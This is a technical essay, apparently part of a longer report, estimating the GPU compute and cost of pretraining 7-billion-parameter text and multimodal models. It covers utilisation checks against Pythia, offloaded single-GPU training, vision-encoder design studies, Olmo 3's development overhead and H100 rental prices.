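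### Checking the projections against real runs

The projected eleven weeks for a 7B run on eight A100s, which would put it within reach of a well-equipped and patient group, is almost certainly too low. Training Pythia-6.9B on 300 billion tokens took 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.24 × 10²² FLOPs. Eight A100s would need 58 days at their full rated speed, so finishing in 77 days requires 75 per cent utilisation. The projection for eight H100s implies 57 per cent. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, the projected 72 A100-days imply 94 per cent, which is hard to believe of any real training run. By comparison, *MegaScale* (2024) reports 55.2 per cent on 12,288 GPUs for ByteDance's heavily engineered training system.

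Two sets of full-length runs can be compared directly. *Pythia* (2023) lists the GPU-hours of the original runs, which used 40 GB A100s. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) retrained several of the smaller Pythia models on the same number of tokens, mainly on sixteen 80 GB A100s, to study the effect of changing the data order.

| Model | A100-hours projected by Khandelwal and colleagues | A100-hours used in *Pythia* | A100-hours used by Elgaar and Amiri |
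|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 336 | 1,030 | 1,140 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,200 | 2,540 | 2,730 |
| Pythia-1B | 1,728 | 4,830 | 5,700 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 14,784 | 33,500 | – |

The real runs took between two and three and a half times as long as projected. The original 6.9B run reached about 33 per cent utilisation. Some of this gap may be a genuine gain from tuning, because the original run was spread over 128 GPUs with less memory each, and Elgaar and Amiri kept the original training recipe and do not report tuning for speed. It is unclear from the figures how much of the gap is tuning and how much is work that the benchmark missed.

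High utilisation on a single machine is possible, at least in a benchmark. Schultheis and Alistarh measured 71 per cent for a 7B model in 16-bit arithmetic on one RTX 4090, using code they wrote for the purpose. But a gaming card calculates more slowly than an A100 and is easier to keep busy. On four L40S cards, the same code reached 38 per cent, apparently because the cards slowed down to limit heat or power use.

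Timing a few steps on random data can miss such slowdowns, and it leaves out the time spent reading real data, saving checkpoints and recovering from faults. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge that real runs may have additional overhead. Saving a checkpoint takes little time. On Argonne's Aurora supercomputer, Foreman measured a 24-second pause for each checkpoint of a 20-billion-parameter model. Faults can waste much more time. Foreman's rule of thumb is that a machine fails about once a year, which gives a four-month run on one machine roughly a one-in-four chance of an interruption. In one of Argonne's runs, training stopped after 37 steps without any error message. A monitoring program detected this half an hour later, on a Friday night, and restarted the job. Without the program, the GPUs might have sat idle all weekend.

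Training Pythia-6.9B on eight A100s would take 105 days at 55 per cent utilisation and 175 days at the original run's 33 per cent, so a group planning such a run should allow between three and a half and six months. Eight H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would take about six and a half weeks. On either machine, the model would be trained on a twentieth as many tokens as Olmo 3 7B.

### Training on a single GPU

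No setting worked on one GPU, partly because of limited system memory. Khandelwal and colleagues allowed 64 GB of it per GPU, but the master copy of the weights and the optimiser's averages for Pythia-6.9B alone take 83 GB. Newer software combined with more system memory has removed this obstacle.

Schultheis and Alistarh trained a 7B model on an RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card with 16 GB of memory. Their program stores the master copy of the weights and both of the optimiser's averages in 16 bits with random rounding, and does most of the matrix arithmetic in 8 bits. It keeps only about two layers on the card at any time and needs 54 GB of system memory. To check 8-bit training, they pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, and its loss stayed close to that of a 16-bit run. They caution that low-precision training often works in short runs but fails in longer ones,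 and they do not expect their users to go far beyond the compute-optimal number of tokens.

MegaTrain, by Yuan and colleagues, handles much larger models by keeping all the weights, gradients and optimiser data in system memory and using the GPU only for calculation. While the GPU works on one layer, the program copies in the next. During the backward pass, the GPU recalculates activations one block of layers at a time and sends each layer's gradients back to system memory. The CPU then updates the weights, because that step involves little arithmetic but a lot of data, which would otherwise have to cross the slow link to the GPU. In one test, training speed fell by 31 per cent when copying and calculation did not overlap.

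Since the GPU never holds more than a few layers, adding layers uses almost no extra GPU memory. Yuan and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model with one H200 (a version of the H100 with more memory) and 1.5 terabytes of system memory. On a single A100, MegaTrain trained a 7B model 2.4 times as fast as the better of two older offloading systems. However, Yuan and colleagues tested accuracy only by fine-tuning existing models on mathematics problems, not over a long pretraining run.

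The table shows how long a compute-optimal run would take at the speeds both teams measured for 7B models. The GH200 joins an H100-class GPU to a CPU and 480 GB of system memory through an unusually fast link.

| Hardware | Measured by | Speed | Days for 140 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 3090 | Yuan and colleagues | 768 tokens per second | 2,110 |
| One RTX 5060 Ti | Schultheis and Alistarh | 1,400 tokens per second | 1,160 |
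| One A100 | Yuan and colleagues | 128 trillion FLOPs per second | 530 |
| One RTX 4090 | Schultheis and Alistarh | 4,300 tokens per second | 380 |
| One GH200 | Yuan and colleagues | 284 trillion FLOPs per second | 240 |
| Four RTX 4090s | Schultheis and Alistarh | 16,500 tokens per second | 98 |

A workstation with four gaming cards could therefore complete a compute-optimal 7B run in a little over three months, if it sustained its benchmark speed. Schultheis and Alistarh estimate that the same workstation could train a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in about five weeks on 200 billion tokens, which is well above the compute-optimal number.

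The obstacle to training a competitive 7B model is still the number of FLOPs required, which moving data out of the GPU does not reduce. At MegaTrain's measured speed, one GH200 would need almost 28 years to process the 5.93 trillion tokens used to train Olmo 3 7B. An H100 running continuously at its full rated speed would still need eight years.

These systems are mostly meant for shorter jobs. Yuan and colleagues present MegaTrain as a tool for post-training, where memory is often a tighter limit than compute. *Horizon-LM* (2026) describes a similar design and also draws its conclusions for post-training. At the speed Yuan and colleagues measured on short sequences, about 6,000 tokens per second, one GH200 could fine-tune all the weights of a 7B model on 100 million tokens in under five hours.

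## What images add to the bill

A transformer processes an image as extra tokens, and training on each one takes about as much compute as training on a text token. The compute that images add therefore depends mainly on how many tokens each image becomes and how many images the model trains on. How much of that compute a team needs depends on which pretrained components it reuses.

### From pixels to tokens

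With patches of 14 × 14 pixels, a 224 × 224 image has 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in all. For an image *H* pixels high and *W* pixels wide, with patches *p* pixels across, the number is

$$\frac{H}{p} \times \frac{W}{p}$$

Doubling the height and width quadruples it, so a 448 × 448 image has 1,024 patches.

Each patch consists of 588 numbers, three colour values for each of its 196 pixels. In most multimodal models, a vision encoder processes the patches before they reach the language model, or backbone. The encoder is usually a transformer with a few hundred million parameters. It compares the patches with one another, so its output for each patch also reflects the rest of the picture. A projection (a single matrix multiplication) then gives each output the same width as the backbone's text tokens. An encoder-free model applies only a projection to the 588 numbers, and the backbone has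 to learn everything else about vision. With either design, the backbone typically receives one token per patch.

At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, training a 7-billion-parameter model on one 224 × 224 image (256 tokens) takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 256 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹³ FLOPs. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation does this in 27 milliseconds, about as long as it takes to process 190 words of text. An encoder with 0.4 billion parameters adds around 6 per cent. Developers often compute the loss only on the text, but this saves very little because the image tokens still go through the forward pass, and the backward pass has to calculate how they affected the text predictions.

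| Image size | Tokens | FLOPs per image | H100-days for a billion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 256 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 310 |
| 448 × 448 | 1,024 | 4.3 × 10¹³ | 1,260 |
| 896 × 896 | 4,096 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 5,030 |

Training on a billion small images thus takes nearly twice as much compute as the whole compute-optimal text run of 170 H100-days, not counting captions. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses captions that average about 64 tokens and add a quarter to the compute for each small image.

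Developers have some control over the number of tokens. Brown and colleagues pretrain on 224 × 224 images and switch to 448 × 448 only for a short final stage, because reading charts and printed text requires fine detail. Wu and colleagues reduce the number of tokens by using larger patches. Their patches of 32 × 32 pixels turn a 448 × 448 image into 196 tokens instead of 1,024, though each token then represents five times as many pixels.

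Images also need more storage and preparation than text. A text token takes up 2 to 4 bytes, and a program can tokenize a whole corpus before training starts. If the image encoder is also being trained, the program has to load the images themselves during training. A billion uncompressed 224 × 224 images take up 150 TB, while 256 billion text tokens, which take the same compute to train on, fit into about 1 TB. Compression narrows the gap, but the machine then has to decompress every image fast enough to keep its GPUs busy.

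### Counting the parts that others trained

To compare models built from borrowed parts fairly with models trained from random weights, Brown and colleagues propose lifetime compute, the training compute of every stage that produced the final model:

$$C_{\text{lifetime}} = \sum_{s} C_s$$

The total compute includes pretraining the encoder, any text-only pretraining of the backbone, and the multimodal training. If a team keeps the encoder's weights fixed during multimodal training, the encoder has no backward pass, so it uses only a third of its usual training compute in that stage.

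Borrowed encoders can take a lot of compute to train. SigLIP 2, Google's widely used encoder, was trained on 40 billion image–text samples, which Brown and colleagues convert to 10 trillion image tokens, more than the number of text tokens used for Olmo 3 7B. An encoder has far fewer parameters than a language model, so each token takes less compute, but training a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder on 10 trillion image tokens still takes about 2.5 × 10²² FLOPs, or 720 H100-days at 40 per cent utilisation. That is more than four times the compute of a compute-optimal run for a 7-billion-parameter language model.

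Late fusion appears to need little compute because the usual figures leave out the pretraining of the models it combines. The survey *The Revolution of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) puts the training of LLaVA, an influential early late-fusion model, at a few hundred GPU-hours. A table in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) lists a successor, LLaVA-NeXT Mistral-7B, at 20 hours on eight A100s, or about 7 A100-days. Pretraining a 7-billion-parameter language model on just 1 trillion tokens would take nearly 600 times as many A100-days.

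Whether training a multimodal model from scratch takes less compute than starting from a language model can depend on whether the language model's own training is counted. Shukor and colleagues compared a multimodal model trained from random weights with one that started from DCLM-1B, a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The model trained from scratch caught up on image captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but needed up to a trillion to catch up on text and on documents that mix text with images. Shukor and colleagues conclude that training from scratch could be the more efficient way to reach the same performance, which is reasonable if DCLM-1B's earlier training is counted. But a university group can download DCLM-1B for free, so starting from random weights would mean training on up to a trillion extra tokens, which would take up to about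 175 H100-days for a model with 1 billion parameters.

Both figures are valid. Lifetime compute is the total needed to create a model, while last-stage compute is what a team needs if it has access to existing checkpoints. A group that wants to change what a model learned from text in its first trillion tokens cannot rely on the last-stage figure.

### Published training costs

Universities can afford the kind of late fusion that uses the least compute. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of models for Basque, used 80 A100-hours to align the image and language parts, then 32 A100s for three to four hours of instruction tuning. The total is under 9 A100-days per model.

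At the other extreme, adding images to a finished language model can take as much compute as pretraining one. The Swiss project *Apertus 1.5* (2026) made its open text-only models multimodal through continued pretraining. This took about 225,000 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model, or roughly 9,400 GH200-days, which is slightly more accelerator-days than pretraining Olmo 3 7B took on H100s. The 70-billion-parameter model took 1.5 million GPU-hours. Its original text-only pretraining took around 6 million, according to *Apertus* (2025), so the multimodal stage was about a fifth of the combined total.

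*The Revolution of Multimodal Large Language Models* estimates that three early multimodal models, Flamingo, PaLI and IDEFICS, each took a few hundred thousand GPU-hours to train. Flamingo, at least, used a pretrained language model and a fixed pretrained encoder, so a high figure does not mean that a model started from random weights.

Reported token counts also need checking. *Emu* (2023) describes a 14-billion-parameter model, built from LLaMA-13B and an existing encoder, that trained on 150 billion tokens in about two days on 128 A100s. Passing that many tokens through all 14 billion parameters would take nearly twice the FLOPs those chips can perform in two days at full speed. The count probably includes image patches that the encoder condensed before they reached the language model.

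The table compares these runs with the largest run by Wu and colleagues and the largest by Brown and colleagues, who trained every part themselves. The accelerator-days for those two runs are estimates that assume 40 per cent utilisation.

| Model | Starting point | Training | Accelerator-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral-7B | Pretrained language model and encoder | 8 A100s for 20 hours | 7 A100-days |
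| Emu, 14B | Pretrained language model and encoder | 128 A100s for about 2 days | 256 A100-days |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B | Pretrained language model | 225,000 GPU-hours | 9,400 GH200-days |
| Wu and colleagues, 3B active parameters | Random weights | 325 billion tokens | 170 H100-days |
| Brown and colleagues, 6.4B | Random weights | 3.1 × 10²² FLOPs | 910 H100-days |

The 6.4-billion-parameter model comes closest to a 7B multimodal model trained from scratch. Its compute budget would have been enough to train on about 750 billion text tokens, an eighth of the number used to train Olmo 3 7B.

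### How much extra compute a mixed run needs

A team that pretrains on text and images together has to decide whether to add the images to the text or replace some of the text with them. Wu and colleagues, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent, measured how much extra compute a model needs to keep its language ability intact. They trained mixture-of-experts models in six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, on 250 billion text tokens. They added 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens from captioned images and web documents with pictures. The models have no encoder, and the loss covers only the text tokens.

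If *r* is the ratio of multimodal to text tokens, adding the multimodal tokens to an otherwise unchanged run multiplies its compute by 1 + *r*. Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether a mixed run needs all of that extra compute to reach the same loss on text as a text-only run. They fitted the loss for each mixture with the curve

$$L_{\text{text}} = E + \left(\frac{C_c(r)}{C_{\text{text}}}\right)^{\beta}$$

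where $C_{\text{text}}$ is the compute spent on text tokens. *E* and β are the same for every mixture, so only $C_c(r)$ shows the effect of the images. The total compute needed, relative to the text-only run, is then

$$(1 + r)\,\Gamma_r, \qquad \Gamma_r = \frac{C_c(r)}{C_c(0)}$$

| Multimodal tokens per text token (*r*) | Compute added by the tokens | Γ | Extra compute needed to match text-only loss |
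|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.952 | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.915 | 9.8% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.899 | 16.9% |

Because Γ is below 1, the mixed runs needed 5 to 10 per cent less compute on pure text to reach a given text loss. This may be partly because captions and illustrated web pages also contain words, so the model learns some language from the multimodal tokens too.

The benchmark results agree with the fitted curves. When trained on 250 billion tokens of text, the largest model averaged 44.8 per cent on 16 text benchmarks if its training included no images and 46.0 per cent if it included the most. Models trained on images also did better on some text-only puzzles about mazes and maps, and their lead grew with model size. Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern in dense models. Their multimodal models scored, on average, within a point of text-only models trained on the same amount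 of text. At equal total compute, they scored 0.5 to 3.9 points lower, mainly because images had replaced some of the text.

An extra 16.9 per cent would add 29 H100-days to a compute-optimal 7B run of 170 H100-days. The same increase would raise a run as long as Olmo 3 7B's from 8,900 H100-days to about 10,400. Keeping all the text and adding 30 per cent more tokens would raise that longer run to about 11,600 H100-days.

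The estimate for the long run is a considerable extrapolation. The largest model in the study had 3 billion active parameters and used about as many FLOPs as the compute-optimal 7B run. No mixture went above *r* = 0.3, while Brown and colleagues chose about 0.43 for their own main experiments. The rule also assumes that the team can divide the new budget optimally between model size and tokens, so a model of fixed size may not recover its text loss. Even a model that does recover it may still perform poorly on images.

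Researchers agree less on how to divide a larger compute budget between model size and training tokens. For dense multimodal models, Shukor and colleagues found that the best size grows with compute to the power 0.53 and the best number of tokens to the power 0.47, close to the equal growth that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for text. For mixture-of-experts models, Shukor and colleagues recommend putting most of the increase into tokens, with exponents of 0.36 for active parameters and 0.66 for tokens. Wu and colleagues found nearly the opposite for text loss, with exponents of 0.65 for size and 0.35 for tokens. The two teams used different numbers of experts and measured different losses, and neither set of exponents looks reliable enough for planning an expensive run.

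### Whether the encoder has to come pretrained

If good vision required an encoder like SigLIP 2, a group starting from random weights would need hundreds of additional H100-days. Brown and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, tested whether such an encoder is necessary, using backbones of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters. They trained all the components themselves on the same collection of text and images and compared designs at equal lifetime compute. Their main measure is the average score on 16 sets of questions about images, after the same short fine-tuning for every model. A model given only blank images scores 28, because some questions can be answered by guessing or from the wording.

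Pretraining the encoder separately brought little or no benefit. With a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone and a compute budget of 1.04 × 10²² FLOPs, an encoder trained from scratch with the backbone scored 49.0. Four encoders pretrained in different ways, each using 15 per cent of the budget, scored between 47.2 and 49.3. Using 60 per cent of the budget on the encoder clearly made the model worse. With a 4-billion-parameter backbone, the from-scratch encoder scored at least 3 points higher than the pretrained ones, though this comparison disadvantaged the pretrained encoders because they used 27 per cent of a smaller budget.

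The result held when the compute for pretraining the encoder was not counted. Brown and colleagues gave several models the same multimodal training but started them from encoders with progressively more pretraining. Longer pretraining raised the encoders' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, from 80.4 to 84.4 per cent. But the finished models' scores on questions about images fell from 43.2 to 41.6, compared with 43.5 for a model whose encoder was trained from scratch.

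For a university group, the main weakness of this evidence is that all the encoders were trained on the same images as the multimodal models. The longest pretraining run covered around 13 billion examples, a third of SigLIP 2's total, by repeating the same billion or so images 13 times. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an encoder trained on additional data might still help, and the encoders that a group can download have been trained on such data.

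Removing the encoder altogether lowered the score from 44.4 to 39.0 with the 1.7-billion-parameter backbone and 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The drop was largest on charts and printed text, from 38.2 to 25.2. Across backbones from 1.7 to 6.4 billion parameters, encoder-free models needed 2.6 to 3.1 times as much compute to reach the same score as models with an encoder, though text scores were about equal. Enlarging the backbone by 0.4 billion parameters, the size of the encoder, did not close the gap. Reserving the same number of parameters for image tokens in the backbone's first eight layers did, raising the score to 45.0. The benefit apparently comes from having weights that process only images, whether or not they form a separate encoder.

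Larger patches can also narrow the gap. One encoder-free model, with a four-layer network in place of the simple projection, matched the encoder when it compressed 640 × 640 images into 256 tokens, but it did not match the encoder on 224 × 224 images.

Developers of large models have not settled on one way to encode images. Brown and colleagues note that Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch with the backbone and that Google's Gemma 4 has no encoder. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling without an encoder but gave its successor, Inkling 2 Small, one with 292 million parameters.

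### Why an earlier study found no benefit from encoders

Shukor and colleagues, mostly at Apple, had reached a different conclusion in 2025. They trained 457 models from scratch, most with 0.3 to 4 billion parameters, and found that encoder-free models matched models with an encoder and did slightly better at small sizes. The encoder-free models also trained faster and used less memory.

Brown and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the encoder's learning rate. Shukor and colleagues had tried a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the backbone's rate, but never the full rate. When Brown and colleagues retrained a 1-billion-parameter model with the encoder at a hundredth of the full rate, its score on questions about images fell from 36.3 to 31.2, about the same as the encoder-free model's 31.0.

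Brown and colleagues also object to Shukor and colleagues' measure, which averages the loss over captions, mixed documents and plain text. Better vision doesn't lower the loss on plain text and, in the newer experiments, hardly lowers it on mixed documents. In one comparison at 1.7 billion parameters, two models had the same averaged loss, although the one with an encoder scored 4.8 points higher on questions about images. The newer study also used detailed captions written by another model, while the earlier one used captions from the web. When Brown and colleagues combined web captions with the low learning rate, they reproduced the earlier result that caption loss was lower without an encoder.

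This explanation is convincing because it reproduces the original finding by changing specific settings. The learning rate probably matters more than the averaged loss. When Shukor and colleagues fine-tuned some of their models and tested them directly on images, the encoder-free model also came out slightly ahead, 47.6 to 46.8, and an averaged training loss cannot have produced that difference. The episode is also a warning about compute budgets, because a study of several hundred models may have reached the wrong conclusion because of one setting the team had not tried.

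### Adding vision late

Late fusion teaches vision only after language. Brown and colleagues tested whether this order matters by training 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same number of image–text examples and varying only when the images began. The model that saw images from the first step scored 42.5 on questions about images. Models that started on images after 25, 50 or 75 per cent of training scored 35.0, 35.1 and 34.4, with no loss of text ability. Because the shortest delay lowered the score about as much as the longest, the harm seems to come from starting with text alone rather than from the length of the delay.

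Another of their experiments makes this look much less serious. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of text, then added a from-scratch encoder and trained on a mixture of text and images for the last quarter of the compute. It scored 48.6, against 49.3 for a model that had seen images from the start. Adding images late slightly improved the version with image-only weights inside the backbone, which scored 50.1 against 49.2, but made the encoder-free version much worse, at 39.8 against 45.4.

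The amount of image data may account for the different outcomes. The last quarter of the longer run included the equivalent of nearly 100 billion tokens of image–text data, while the delayed models were trained on only about 22 billion in total. Models that start training on images late may need more of them to catch up. Brown and colleagues did not test this directly, and both experiments used a single backbone size.

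The longer experiment is encouraging for groups that lack the compute to start from random weights. The whole run took 1.56 × 10²² FLOPs, or about 460 H100-days at 40 per cent utilisation. A group with a suitable text checkpoint would need to run only the last quarter, about 115 H100-days, to get a model that answers questions about images almost as well. Using a pretrained encoder as well worked poorly in this setting. It scored only 43.5, or 46.1 with a better learning rate, even with the encoder's own training left out of the compute count. Similar scores would not show that a model built on a text checkpoint had learned in the same way as one trained from scratch, which matters to a group studying the learning process.

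### Generating images and processing video

A model that produces images has to predict image tokens as well as process them. One common method uses a separately trained tokeniser to convert each image into codes from a fixed vocabulary, which the model can then predict as it predicts words. Shukor and colleagues point out that some models described as trained from scratch depend on such a pretrained tokeniser. Predicting an image token takes about as much arithmetic as processing one. The additional compute goes mostly to the tokeniser, the extra training examples and the higher resolution needed for good pictures.

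*AIA* (2025) gives an idea of how image resolution affects training time. It trained two existing models further on equal amounts of image understanding and image generation, using 64 H800s, a variant of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Training Janus-Pro, which has 7 billion parameters and uses images of about 384 × 384 pixels, took one day. Training Emu3, which has 8 billion parameters and uses images of about 720 × 720 pixels, took ten days, or 640 H800-days. The larger images have 3.5 times as many pixels, and the rest of the difference presumably comes from how each model divides an image into tokens and from the training software.

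At one frame per second and 256 tokens per frame, a one-minute video clip becomes 15,360 tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on a million such clips would take about 19 H100-days by the 6*ND* estimate, and attention over such long sequences would add nearly a third. At 448 × 448 pixels, each clip would have about 61,000 tokens, and attention would take up most of the arithmetic. Developers therefore use only a few frames. *Emu*, for instance, took eight from each video, at 224 × 224 pixels.

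## Why a research project costs several times its final run

Training one compute-optimal model with 7 billion parameters takes about 170 H100-days, but a controlled pretraining experiment needs at least two models. Researchers also need to know how much two models trained with the same setup can differ. They must first find settings that work, and some of their runs will fail.

### What a controlled comparison needs

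Researchers call each version of the recipe in a comparison an arm. The training program sets the initial weights and shuffles the data at random, both from a starting number called the seed, so two runs with the same recipe but different seeds produce models with somewhat different scores. If a group trains one model per arm and the scores differ by two points, it cannot tell whether the recipe or the seed caused the difference.

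Testing the models on more questions does not solve this. Tice and colleagues' 4,174 scenarios keep the standard error from the choice of questions below one percentage point for each model, but they cannot reveal how a model trained with another seed would have scored. For that, the group has to repeat the training. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation σ, and each arm has *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between the arms' averages is

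$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With three seeds per arm, the standard error of the difference between the two arms' average scores is 0.82σ, where σ is the standard deviation of scores between seeds. The group also has to estimate σ from the same six runs, which makes the usual significance test stricter, so the averages must differ by about 2.3σ to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If σ is 2 points, that means a difference of at least 4.5 points. Five seeds per arm would lower the threshold to about 3 points. Three seeds are therefore enough to detect large effects but may miss small ones. A group could save runs by measuring σ on smaller models, but it may differ at full size.

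Both arms also need suitable training settings. The disagreement over vision encoders depended partly on a learning rate that Shukor and colleagues had not tried. Exposing that problem would have required additional tuning runs, not repeats of the same runs with more seeds.

Faults also take up time. During the post-training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues needed about 18 hours of computing to try a range of learning rates for preference training, but an unstable cluster stretched the work over several days. The reinforcement learning that followed took about five days, including at least one lost to stability problems.

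### The full account for Olmo 3

Few developers publish how much compute a whole project used. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the figures for both sizes of Olmo 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The project took 8.34 million H100-hours, 5.6 times the 1.49 million used for the final runs. The remaining 82.2 per cent went to development: searches for good settings, failed runs, trials of different data mixtures, and ablations, which are runs that remove or change one ingredient to measure its effect.

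For the 7-billion-parameter models, the final runs break down as follows.

| Stage | H100-hours | H100-days |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on about 6 trillion tokens | 234,475 | 9,770 |
| Midtraining on 100 billion tokens | 4,848 | 202 |
| Training on long documents, 50 billion tokens | 4,781 | 199 |
| Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, about 23 billion tokens | 2,409 | 100 |
| **Shared base, total** | **246,513** | **10,270** |
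| Further post-training of the model that answers directly | 4,169 | 174 |
| Further post-training of the model that reasons first | 10,046 | 419 |

The shared base includes one stage that normally counts as post-training, the fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. The developers found that this stage improved even the direct model's mathematics and code, so they built both finished models on top of it, which is why Morrison and colleagues include it. Pretraining still makes up 95 per cent of the shared base. Pretraining took about a tenth more accelerator-days than the 8,900 that the measured training speed implies, probably because of crashes, restarts and slow periods.

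Post-training added less than 2 per cent to the base for the direct model and about 4 per cent for the reasoning model. Most of the direct model's share went to reinforcement learning, mainly to generating the answers that the training program then scores, which took 3,305 of the 4,169 hours. Reasoning models produce much longer answers, averaging more than 10,000 tokens, and the chips that update the weights spent about three quarters of their time waiting for them. At 32 billion parameters, post-training took almost 14 times as many hours for the reasoning model as for the direct one.

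Development hours are spread very differently from final-run hours. The next table covers both model sizes.

| Stage | Final runs (H100-hours) | Development (H100-hours) | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285,000 | 2,790,000 | 3.2 |
| Midtraining, long documents and data mixing | 62,000 | 2,419,000 | 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,000 | 278,000 | 14 |
| Preference training | 1,900 | 65,000 | 35 |
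| Reinforcement learning | 115,000 | 1,297,000 | 12 |

The multiples are highest for midtraining and preference training, where final runs are short and each trial takes few hours, so researchers run more experiments. An earlier study by some of the same researchers put development at only about half of the total, for models of up to 13 billion parameters and a process centred on pretraining. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of stages, each with its own settings and data to work out.

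The 8.34 million hours do not include about 4.9 million hours that the developers used on AMD chips at the Frontier supercomputer to generate synthetic training data and filter prompts. Morrison and colleagues list these hours separately because one of those chips does less work in an hour than an H100.

A university group should not simply multiply the compute for its own final runs by 5.6. The Allen Institute wanted the best models it could make at two sizes, and it developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or smaller before applying it to the larger model, so the development hours served both. A group testing one hypothesis can download the finished recipe, including the data mixture, and skip most of the search. It can skip less of the search if its experiment departs far from the recipe, for instance by adding images, because the published settings may no longer suit the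 model.

### How companies divide their spending

Companies appear to spend an even smaller share on final runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of final runs at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the research computing spending that each company reported before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated the cost of the runs from the FLOPs each company's released models needed, assuming a range of utilisation rates and rental prices. Final runs came to 22.6 per cent of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent of $216 million at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6 per cent of about $5 billion.

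The estimates are uncertain. One video model accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's training cost, and without that model family the company's share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a plausible range of 6 to 24 per cent. Denain and Wu also note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so experiments make up a smaller share of the total computation than of the total cost.

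Morrison and colleagues take these figures to support their 82.2 per cent. The two are only loosely comparable, because the companies' spending includes basic research, synthetic data and models they never released, whereas the Olmo 3 percentage excludes data generation and covers one family of models. Still, both sets of figures show that it is wrong to quote the price of a final run as the price of a model, as people often do.

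Denain and Wu also considered whether companies trailing the leaders can skip experiments that others have already done. A university group that reuses a published recipe would be an extreme case of this. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

### A university project

*LinMix* is closer to what an academic group might attempt. In it, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) studied how to choose the proportions of different kinds of text in a pretraining corpus. They trained about 7,200 tiny models, with 30 to 100 million parameters, on different mixtures and fitted a linear formula for how much each kind of text helps. They then trained 44 larger models to compare their method's recommended mixtures with those from rival methods.

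Baniecki and colleagues estimate that their whole project used 51,000 GH200-hours, 30 times as many as its largest single run and enough to occupy eight GH200s for almost nine months. Training one model with about 4 billion parameters on 80 billion tokens took about 1,700 hours, and training one with about 1 billion parameters on 32 billion tokens took 233. The ten larger models used 17,000 hours in all, the 34 smaller ones about 8,100, and the tiny models 6,600. Evaluation brought the total for the published experiments to about 34,000 hours, and the rest of the estimate is preliminary work and failed jobs.

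Even so, they trained each of the 44 models only once, which let them try more configurations. When they sorted the corpus into 24 kinds of text, their mixture scored 56.8 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, against 56.3 for the best rival. A different seed could easily reverse a gap that small. With 288 kinds, the scores were 61.5 and 55.0. Chance is a much less likely explanation for that gap, but calculating how unlikely would require repeated runs, which they didn't do.

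### What an H100-hour costs

Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model cost $2.75 million, at $2 per H100-hour. They count all 1,024 chips in the cluster for the 56 days from the start of training to the final evaluation, although the first nine and a half days of pretraining used only half of them. This is realistic because customers who rent a cluster pay for idle chips too, but the estimate leaves out development. At the same rate, the 8.34 million chip-hours behind the whole Olmo 3 family would cost $16.7 million.

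Whether $2 is a fair price depends on the date and the kind of rental. A list price is what a provider advertises for hourly, or on-demand, use. A spot price is the current market rate for short rentals, although cloud companies also use "spot" for spare machines they can take back at short notice. A contract price applies to a commitment of months or years, often partly paid in advance.

The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks all of these. Its price history, published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, puts the middle half of H100 contract prices at $1.45 to $2.00 an hour in December 2025, so $2 was a cautious assumption when Ettinger and colleagues published it. By April 2026 the range had risen to $2.10 to $2.70. On-demand H100s, which had cost $2.20 to $3.00 in January, were sold out from February. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described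 how hard it was to rent a cluster. The firm's composite index, which gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies, stayed close to $2.80 during those months and did not reflect the shortage.

Prices later in the year were similar to the top of the spring contract range. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals at neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, up 4.6 per cent from a month earlier. The median advertised price that week was $3.53, across 36 listings. EconoTimes does not name the publisher of either series and warns that they are not directly comparable, but one would expect advertised prices to be higher, since large customers rarely pay them.

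Advertised prices also vary widely between providers. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s listed in July from $1.38 an hour on marketplaces to more than $12 at the largest cloud companies. Google listed a machine with eight H100s at $88.49 an hour, or $11.06 per chip. A researcher who budgets from a well-known cloud company's price page could overestimate a project's cost by a factor of four.

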